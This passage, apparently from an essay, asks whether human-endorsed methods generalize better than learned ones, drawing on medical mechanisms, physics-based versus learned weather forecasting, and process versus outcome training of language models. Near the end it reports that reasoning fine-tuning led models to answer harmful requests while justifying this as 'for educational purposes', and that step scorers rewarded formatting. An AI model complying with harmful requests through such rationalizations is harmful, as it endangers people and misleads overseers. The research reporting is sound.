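The philosopher Daniel Steel has made the most detailed case that human endorsement tracks causal structure. He starts from a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose scientists want to know whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats also causes it in people. They could argue that the mechanism is the same in both. But if they already knew the whole mechanism in people, they would not need to study rats.

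Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Scientists first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Differences early in the process matter only if they lead to differences later, so checking a few late stages may be enough.

Steel's example is aflatoxin, a toxin that causes far more liver cancer in rats than in mice. The first stage of metabolism turns it into the same product in rats, mice and humans. In the second stage, mice detoxify that product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. Steel concludes that rats are the better guide to the danger for people.

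Howick and colleagues make four objections:

- People's knowledge of mechanisms is often wrong or incomplete, as CAST showed.
- Scientists usually discover mechanisms in tightly controlled laboratories, so the mechanisms themselves may not carry over. St. John's wort speeds up enzymes that break down many steroids in the laboratory, but in a clinical study it did not lower the levels of certain steroids in patients.
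- Mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes deepen depression.
- Comparative process tracing does not escape the circle, because the comparison requires studies of humans, and those make the animal study redundant.

The last objection seems too strong. Howick and colleagues themselves point out that the human evidence on the second stage came from blood samples and did not measure cancer, so it can't replace the rat study, which did. The rat study shows what happens when the body fails to detoxify aflatoxin, and the blood samples show that human bodies resemble rats' in that respect. Neither finding would be enough alone. The theory of transportability combines partial knowledge of two settings in the same way.

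The objection about incomplete knowledge is much harder to answer. Steel's method requires scientists to know which stages of a mechanism could differ and to be sure that no other pathway bypasses the stages they check. Even a complete list leaves considerable doubt. If a mechanism has five stages, and each has an independent 90% chance of working the same way in the new population, the chance that all five do is $0.9^5$, or 59%. A pathway missing from the list would lower that chance further.

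Predicting a failure takes much less knowledge, because one broken link is a good reason to expect trouble. Benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, killed some elderly patients after it went on sale. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors had reason to be suspicious without knowing everything else about the drug. Howick and colleagues accept this case and think knowledge of mechanisms often helps by prompting caution. They also accept cases where doctors can check the crucial link in the patient. For example, aspirin helps after a stroke caused by a blocked artery but can harm after one caused by a burst artery, and a scan shows which kind the patient has had.

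People's causal knowledge is more useful for identifying where a method may fail than for guaranteeing that it will work. Either would strengthen the argument for endorsed methods, but a warning helps only if someone can act on it.

### Three grounds for endorsing a step

These cases conflict less than they seem to, because the people in them endorsed steps for different reasons. A person may endorse a step because people have tested it by intervention, because it follows from things they have tested, or because it looks familiar.

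An intervention is the best ground for endorsement because it separates causes from correlations directly. A randomized trial assigns the treatment by chance, so a benefit in the trial doesn't depend on which patients would have recovered anyway. But a tested step may still fail outside the conditions of the test, as happened when elderly patients took benoxaprofen. It also matters exactly what people tested. Before CAST, doctors had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but they extended their justified confidence in that claim to the untested claim that the drugs would prevent deaths.

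Deriving a step from tested knowledge can take people further. A pharmacologist who knows how the liver handles a drug can predict a problem in patients whom no trial included. But the prediction can fail if the premises leave out something relevant, and in biology it is usually impossible to be sure that they don't. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem. If a man uses six masks a day, he uses twelve in two days, and no undiscovered fact will change that. A person who checks each line of a calculation therefore has much better reason to endorse it than a person who checks each line of a treatment plan, so good results from supervising mathematical steps may overstate what supervision would achieve in medicine.

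Familiarity is the weakest ground for endorsing a step, and it covers the useless actions on the puzzle box, the zipper that people think they understand, and some of the customs of bow-making. Steps usually become familiar because people have used them often with acceptable results, so familiarity is a form of selection for success. Someone who endorses a step only because it is familiar has judged it by much the same standard as ordinary training, though perhaps over a longer history and a wider range of conditions. That history is some evidence for the step, but it can't rule out that the step relies on an unstable correlation that has held so far.

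The premise is therefore defensible for steps that rest on interventions or that people have derived from them with few gaps. It fails for steps that merely look right. Reviewers seldom have to state which of these grounds they are relying on, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that they can't always tell. A model that grades the steps in their place may add its own errors.

Even correct beliefs about causes don't guarantee a better method, since the models that Nastl and Hardt restricted to causal features did not generalize better. But a doctor can use such beliefs to recognize that a classifier that relies on chest tubes shouldn't be trusted.

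## Understood and learned models outside their training range

Weather forecasting allows a more direct test of the argument than medicine does. A physics-based forecast comes from a program that solves equations people have examined and judged sound. The fourth premise, that the system carries out the endorsed method, holds because the computer executes every line of the program. Researchers can run such a program beside a learned model and compare how accurately each forecasts weather beyond the learned model's training data.

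### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and calculates how the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the day of the forecast. The equations express the conservation of mass and energy, together with Newton's second law, which for a parcel of air is

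$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p \;-\; 2\boldsymbol{\Omega}\times\mathbf{v} \;+\; \mathbf{g} \;+\; \mathbf{F}.$$

The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The terms on the right are the push from differences in pressure $p$ on air of density $\rho$, the sideways deflection due to the Earth's rotation $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$, gravity, and friction. Nothing in the equation changes when the wind exceeds the strongest on record. Friction is a partial exception, because much of it comes from turbulence smaller than a grid cell, which programmers have to approximate.

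A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. FourCastNet, an early example, takes the state of the atmosphere $x(t)$, described by 20 variables across a global grid, and outputs the state six hours later:

$$x(t + 6\text{ hours}) = M(x(t), \theta).$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the network's outputs match past weather. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast. A trained network runs at least 10,000 times faster than a leading physics-based model.

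The "past weather" is usually ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Learned forecasts also generally start from conditions estimated by a physics-based system. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modeling deteriorated, the data that learned models rely on would too. The two kinds of forecast therefore share a good deal of physics and differ mainly in how they compute the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

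### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, then tested it on real storms of the kind they had removed. They deleted every sample in which the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, roughly those with a Category 3 to 5 cyclone, which made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data that lacked a random quarter but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different starting values and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

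All three versions forecast everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones about equally well. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the intensity of a Category 5 storm. When a forecast began a day before the storm's pressure fell to 988, the predicted storm's strengthening slowed sharply after about a day, and its pressure barely fell below 980. Category 5 in these data means below 970. When a forecast began a day after the storm had crossed the threshold, the model predicted weakening. The version missing a random quarter of the data did about as well as the version trained on everything, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the failure.

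The training data still contained pressures below 988 in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses instead of from condensing water vapor, and their winds relate differently to pressure. Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic, and found that strong tropical cyclones in the other ocean did help. These versions predicted that all the test storms in the ocean without strong training examples would intensify, often to well below 970. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those from the full training data.

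FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned to a new place, but not to an unfamiliar intensity. Unfamiliar values require the right functional form, and physics supplies one here. In a tropical cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground, the wind speed $V$ at distance $r$ from the center approximately satisfies

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $f$ depends on latitude. At a latitude of 20 degrees and 50 kilometers from the center, a wind of 30 meters per second requires the surface to rise outward by 2.0 meters per kilometer. A wind of 60 requires 7.6. Someone who had studied only the weaker storm and assumed a straight line would expect 4.0.

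The version trained on everything also violated this balance within about 200 kilometers of the center, to a similar degree, yet it forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. Not having learned the balance may therefore not explain why the other version failed, and Sun and colleagues doubt that forcing a network to respect it would be enough. They expect other learned models to fail in the same way, though they tested only FourCastNet and only on tropical cyclones.

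### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models on record-breaking weather. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, there were 162,751 cases on land that broke these records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, though a single heatwave can account for many cases. Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

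Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES on all weather taken together, but HRES was more accurate than all three on the records at almost every lead time, the interval between making a forecast and the weather it describes. Charts in a talk by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the temperature errors at lead times of up to ten days, with scales that run to 4 °C for all weather, 8 °C for heat records and 10 °C for cold records.

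The learned models also forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record, and that physical principles let HRES forecast beyond it.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

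In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI forecasts and took no part in the comparison, calls the three learned models an "older generation". These models predict a single number for each place and time, and training on squared error pushes that number toward the average of the possible outcomes. In October 2026, several groups argued that this makes a comparison on observed records misleading.

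If the best available information gives the next day's temperature a normal distribution with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the ideal forecast of the average is 38 °C. On days that break a record of 40 °C, this forecast will be about 3 °C too low on average. On days that break the record by more than 2 °C, it will be about 4.7 °C too low on average. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though nobody could have made a better forecast of the average.

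Growing underestimates therefore don't prove that a model failed to extrapolate. But this doesn't fully explain why HRES did better, because HRES simulates one possible outcome, and an outcome picked at random from the same distribution would also average 38 °C on those days.

Part of the explanation is that HRES forecasts heat records too often. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a team that includes the lead author of the original comparison, counted misses and false alarms in 2022. A false alarm here is a forecast record that did not occur, and the table gives false alarms as a share of all forecast records:

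| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms, heat | Wind records missed | False alarms, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred. It generally had the smallest errors when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases in which a record was broken. At longer lead times, it did much worse than the learned models on a score that also counts false alarms, though that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration, meaning how well the forecast values match what happens. But forecasting too many extremes can't explain HRES's lower miss rate on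 wind, since it forecast about the right number of wind records.

Ensembles allow a fairer comparison. An ensemble is a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes, so researchers can check whether the forecasts assigned a record a reasonable probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat records from 2022. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for one learned ensemble and 11% to 21% for the other. The error of the ensemble average on records was 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the learned ensembles and 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the physics-based one. The learned ensembles also did better against measurements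 from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin.

Wessel and colleagues fixed much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from earlier years. The correction reduced the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to between 9% and 16%. So even an understood model benefited from a correction selected for success, though its probabilities for records were still less accurate than those of the learned ensembles.

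*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold past the old record in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. For forecasts of heat two days ahead, four learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one at the record, and 55% to 62% better two steps beyond it. If the learned models' forecasts were capped near the record, we would expect their advantage to shrink beyond it.

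The learned ensembles' advantage for heat two steps beyond the record is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases went that far beyond it, and most of the improvement came from cases in which such heat did not occur. The physics-based ensemble forecast it about eight times as often as it happened in ERA5, and the learned ensembles gained by raising fewer false alarms. Some of their advantage may also come from using ERA5 both to define the records and to train the learned models. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, had an 18% larger error than the physics-based one. For cold, the learned ensembles did better on the extremes that occurred. For wind, the results were mixed, and a small learned model did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record.

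Forecasts of tropical cyclones show the same division. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues report in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located cyclones more accurately than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and another learned model tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference value on average.

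Learned models have closed the gap on record heat and moved ahead on most measures, but they have not done so for the strongest winds. These comparisons don't repeat the experiment of Sun and colleagues, because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. A record in one place may resemble weather from somewhere else in the training data, much as a Pacific typhoon resembles an Atlantic hurricane. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they suggest testing for such limits by retraining models without extreme events. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still calls it an open question whether learned models can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

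### Orbits without gravity

A model might also need its knowledge for a new kind of question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from geometric patterns in their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains those patterns, and it also gives the force between a planet and its sun:

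$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they developed what they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples are consistent with many rules, so the rule that a network adopts from them reveals which inputs it treats as alike. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics. They fine-tuned the transformer on each task, meaning that they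 trained it further on a few examples, and recorded its answers for new inputs. For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, they then calculated

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the transformer after fine-tuning on task $D$. A value near zero means that the transformer gives the two inputs almost the same answer in every task. If it relied on Newtonian quantities, this would happen when those quantities were nearly the same for both inputs. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

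They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces directly. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They then gave it forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law.

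That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the positions contained little information about the planets' masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. This might explain errors that depend on a planet's mass, but not formulas that leave out distance, which is clear from the positions.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why accurate prediction wasn't enough. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on sequences of moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it often allowed the same next moves as the true one. Training had only required the network to predict the next move, and it seems to have kept what it needed for that. Similarly, predicting orbits never required the transformer to work out what would happen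 if someone changed a planet's mass, so the theorem on robust agents gives no reason to expect that it would learn about forces.

Human knowledge can supply part of what is missing. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbital data, and recovered the law of gravity from the trained network.

### Choosing the variables by hand

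Climate scientists combine knowledge with learning in a similar way. The grid cells of a global climate model are too large to contain individual clouds, so the model needs a rule that estimates the effect of clouds from the average conditions in a cell. A neural network can learn such a rule from detailed simulations of today's climate, but in a warmer climate its inputs will be unlike its training data.

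In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021), Tom Beucler and colleagues replace the raw inputs with physical quantities that change less between climates. The input that shifts most is specific humidity, the mass of water vapor in a kilogram of air. They transform it into relative humidity, which is the specific humidity $q$ divided by the most that air at the same temperature and pressure can hold:

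$$\text{RH} = \frac{q}{q_{\text{sat}}(T, p)}.$$

Near sea level, saturated air contains about 20 grams of vapor per kilogram at 25 °C and about 25 grams at 29 °C. Air at 80% relative humidity would therefore contain about 16 grams at 25 °C and 20 at 29 °C. The second amount might be outside a network's training range, but 80% would not be. Relative humidity is also closer to the mechanism, because condensation depends on how close the air is to saturation. According to *CERA* (2025), which compares a newer method with this one, the other transformed input measures the buoyancy that would keep a plume of air rising.

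As with the grayscale digits, people choose the inputs and then train the network in the ordinary way. But Beucler and colleagues could not choose the inputs from theory alone. Testing the transformations separately gave a misleading result, which they corrected only by transforming humidity and temperature together. They then worked in order of importance, starting with specific humidity, which had the largest effect on how well the network generalized. *CERA* leaves heating by radiation out of its tests because it isn't clear in advance that the variables that stay stable for clouds would also suit radiation.

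### Fitted approximations inside physical models

The learned cloud rules would replace approximations in physics-based models. Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, call the usual approximations for clouds and convection "quasi-empirical" and a leading cause of uncertainty in climate projections. A physics-based model is therefore only partly an understood method, and its cloud rules may fail in a new climate even if its equations for airflow hold.

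Fitting those rules to today's weather can leave them underspecified, as early case counts did for the simulated epidemic. The rules include settings for how quickly clouds mix with surrounding dry air and how quickly droplets turn into rain. Several combinations of these settings might match today's rainfall equally well but give different rainfall in a warmer climate.

Weather forecasts have a related weakness even in familiar conditions. In the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, the physics-based ensemble underestimated the probability of record heat, especially at night. They note that physics-based models are known to have trouble with the calm, stable layer of air that forms near the ground after dark. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who used a coarser grid, different reference data and more extreme thresholds, found that the same system forecast extreme heat too often. The system can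 forecast temperatures beyond the record, but the probabilities it gives them can still be wrong.

Yuval and O'Gorman replaced the usual approximations in a climate simulation with a random forest, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar training cases. An average of cases that conserve energy also conserves energy, so the forest respected physical constraints, and the simulation ran stably. But an average can't be larger than the largest value in it. If a warmer climate produced stronger heating inside clouds than any training case, the forest could not extrapolate to that heating, even though its predictions would still conserve energy exactly.

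### What makes physics a favorable case

Few subjects have equations as well tested as those for moving air. Experiments unrelated to forecasting established Newton's second law, and it holds at every wind speed a storm can reach. Unlike the workers in Lucas's example, who changed their behavior in response to a policy, the atmosphere doesn't react to forecasts. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right, so physics-based forecasting methods have been selected for success for decades, in addition to being based on understanding. The steps in a doctor's account of a disease or an adviser's account of an economy are less exact, and more of them resemble the cloud rules than the equation for wind.

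Weather is a favorable subject for learned models too, because the same physics operates over every ocean. Decades of global data therefore contain many examples of most kinds of weather, and a kind of storm that is new to one place has often occurred in another. Where the data contain no examples of an event, Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest simulating it with physics-based models and adding the results to the training data. A learned model could then cover conditions that nobody has observed, but only in subjects where people understand the mechanisms well enough to simulate them.

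## Training on endorsed steps and results on unfamiliar tasks

A weather program carries out its equations because programmers wrote them into it, but developers can't write a method into a language model that way. They can show the model good steps or reward it for producing them, and hope that it learns the method and not just how the steps look. If the argument for endorsed methods is right, models trained on good steps should do better on unfamiliar tasks than models trained on results alone.

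### The first comparisons

In an early comparison from 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a model to solve school word problems. One version was trained on its own solutions that reached the right final answer, and another on solutions that people had written. The first got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%, so the human steps hardly improved accuracy. But they seemed to improve the reasoning, since 19.8% of the first version's solutions with right answers contained a mistaken step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These figures are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

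Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one checker on the step labels and another on final answers. Each checker then picked the best of 100 solutions to questions from exams published after the model's training data:

| Exam | Questions | Checker trained on results | Checker trained on steps | Most common answer |
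|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The checker trained on steps got about 21 more questions right than the one trained on results. The results-trained checker did worse on three of the four exams than simply taking the most common answer, though it had slightly beaten that method on problems like those in its training. This suggests that its performance suffered more from the shift. But the shift was mild, and the two checkers had learned from different sets of solutions. A smaller experiment with identical solutions also favored step labels, but it tested only familiar kinds of problem. Lightman and colleagues didn't use either checker to train a model that solves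 problems, so their result concerns choosing among answers.

Other early work agreed with theirs. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that checkers trained on results did worse on solutions written by an unfamiliar model, while checkers trained on steps still helped. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trains step checkers only on easier competition problems, then uses them to train models or select solutions for harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a mixed set of problems this way, although people had supervised only the easy ones.

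According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, outcome rewards have since become common wherever a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and games. In mathematics, models also now rarely reach right answers through wrong reasoning, the problem that worried Uesato and colleagues. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that on competition problems, the validity of models' reasoning almost always matched the correctness of their answers. It explains that a problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

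The result was quite different when models had to pick the better of two responses and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed explanation 26.1% of the time, and a smaller model did so 44.2% of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time on this task. Supervising steps therefore probably helps more on tasks where guessing often works, and mathematics is a poor test of its benefits.

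### When the rules of a task change

A much-cited experiment seemed to show that teaching a model by example makes it worse at unfamiliar tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of continuing a model's training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own responses and receives a reward for good ones. Both started from the same model, which had already had some fine-tuning, and used equal computing power.

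In one task, the model followed directions through a city. The training prompts required it to give its turns as compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test prompts required relative directions, such as "slightly left". In a version that described the streets in words, the model chose 80.8% of moves correctly on the test before further training. Reinforcement learning with compass directions raised this to 91.8%, while further imitation training with them cut it to 1.3%.

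The pattern also held, though less dramatically, in a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with imitation. In the navigation task, the model worked from photographs. It trained on New York and was tested on 18 routes in nine cities. Its score rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with imitation.

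This is weaker evidence against training on endorsed steps than the labels suggest. The model that imitated experts copied one short response for each move, naming the landmark in view, the instruction to follow and the action to take, rather than studying long worked solutions. Chu and colleagues call their reward outcome-based, but in the navigation task it scored every move, giving 1 point for the correct action, −1 for a wrong one and −1.5 for missing a landmark. That is much closer to process supervision than to a single reward for reaching the destination. The navigation result therefore compares copying approved moves with practicing them for a score. The main reward depended on a finished answer only in the card game.

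Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation in these experiments. Without initial fine-tuning, the model gave long, unfocused answers and never earned enough reward to improve. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

Chu and colleagues also trained the model on imitation data that included mistakes and corrections, but it still failed under the new card rule. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning itself, rather than the data, causes memorization. Others soon challenged that conclusion.

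### Varied prompts as varied environments

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to imitate single moves, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, the success rate fell to zero, from 98% for one model and 92% for another.

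As a check, they kept the prompt that asked for numbers but programmed the game to accept only the original words. The two models scored 93% and 90%. The models could therefore still solve the puzzles, but they no longer used the part of the prompt that named the commands.

This is underspecification again. Let $a(s)$ be the best direction in puzzle state $s$, and let $m$ be the list in the prompt that says which word stands for which direction. The correct output is

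$$y = m(a(s)).$$

If every training prompt has the same list $m_0$, then $y$ depends only on $s$. A rule that uses the list and a rule that ignores it give the same answer on every training example, and the rule that ignores it is easier to learn. Lin and colleagues therefore drew four random words for each example and stated their meanings in the prompt, so that a model that ignored the meanings could only guess among the four words.

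Each list acts like a separate environment. The relation between the puzzle and the correct word changes from list to list, but it stays the same if the list is counted as part of the puzzle. No special invariance penalty is necessary, because the prompt contains all the information required to apply the stable rule, and ordinary training already penalizes the unstable one. Moving the coin in CoinRun had the same effect, though in both cases a person had to know what might change.

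Varied prompts fixed the renaming failure but not every failure. Results for one of the two models show the difference:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Renamed commands | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating moves, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Imitating moves, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Imitating worked reasoning, fixed prompt | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| Imitating worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
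| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Harder puzzles also required worked reasoning, as did the original card test, in which face cards take values above any seen in training. On the card test, varied prompts alone raised this model's success rate from 6% to 7%, worked reasoning alone raised it to 86%, and the two together raised it to 89%.

That result seems to support teaching steps, but the steps came from a model rather than from people. Lin and colleagues had first trained that model by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and they kept only its samples with correct answers, so the successful students were imitating steps already selected for success. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well every method did, because it reports the version of each model that did best on average across the tests, including the unfamiliar ones. The reinforcement-learning baseline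 may also have been weak, since the second model solved only 43% of familiar puzzles with it.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer another explanation for the gap. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward $r_k$ with the average for that question:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

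The model learns in proportion to $A_k$. If it gets a question right every time, or wrong every time, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Imitation has no such filter, so a model trained by imitation also learns from examples far beyond its ability.

To test whether the choice of training examples matters, Lu and colleagues trained a model to name objects in photographs, using only examples it had failed eight times out of eight. Its accuracy rose by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but fell by 14.1 on artistic renderings. Training on examples it sometimes got right raised both. When they removed the hardest examples, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar data. The examples contained answers without steps, so the result shows how much the choice of examples matters, not whether steps help.

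### Copying steps and scoring them

Uesato and colleagues counted imitation of human solutions as process-based training, but copying and scoring put different pressures on a model. In imitation, training raises the probability of each piece of an expert's solution $y^*$, given the pieces before it. With scored steps, the model writes its own solution $z$ and training raises its expected score:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{1:t-1}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t r_t(x, z_{1:t})\right].$$

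Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $x$ is the problem. In the first formula, the earlier steps are always the expert's, so the model gets no practice at noticing and repairing its own mistakes. It also loses credit for any step that the expert would have worded differently, even if the step is sound. The second formula rewards a valid step in any wording that the scorer recognizes. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of endorsement, which is approving a step because it is sound, not because it matches a reference answer. But the scorer has to judge correctly steps that nobody wrote in advance.

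Imitation can still teach something that carries over. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained several models on about 20,000 examples each from different sources and tested them on mathematics and on subjects outside the training data. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Training examples | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
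|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| A larger model's tidy solutions | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same solutions with the reasoning that led to them | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Reasoning about a simple arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Training on the human solutions made the model worse at everything in the table. The solutions were short and of mixed quality, and some had missing steps. Nobody had examined them step by step for this experiment, so they were not really endorsed. The best training material was long, exploratory reasoning generated by a model, which Ren and colleagues had kept because the answers were right.

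The last row is the most interesting for the argument because the game, which involves combining numbers to reach a target, teaches almost nothing about programming or science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures it could use elsewhere, such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end. Most people would endorse these procedures. But they helped a weaker model very little, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the full mathematical reasoning, although it copied the reasoning's length.

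Performance outside mathematics often fell early in training and recovered only after several passes through the examples, so a short experiment could wrongly suggest that imitation does not carry over. With the same problems and number of updates, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, though the two did not use equal computing power.

Training on long mathematical reasoning also made models more likely to answer harmful requests. They often justified doing so, for instance by writing that the information was "for educational purposes". Such rationalizations appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the tidy solutions. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its tendency to refuse as one. A reviewer could have approved every line of the mathematics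 and had no reason to expect this.

### Step scorers on unfamiliar solutions

People can't read every step a model writes in training, so a process reward model usually scores the steps. The reward model is also learned, so it can pick up unstable correlations of its own.

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested step scorers on the output of seven language models. The scorers helped ordinary mathematical models choose better solutions, but they didn't help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse. Reasoning models write longer, less orderly solutions that include remarks about their own progress. In one widely used scorer, Dontsov and colleagues found that 80% of the reasoning features they examined responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, and not to mathematics. Good formatting may well go along with good reasoning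 in tidy solutions, and the scorer had in effect learned to treat one as a sign of the other.

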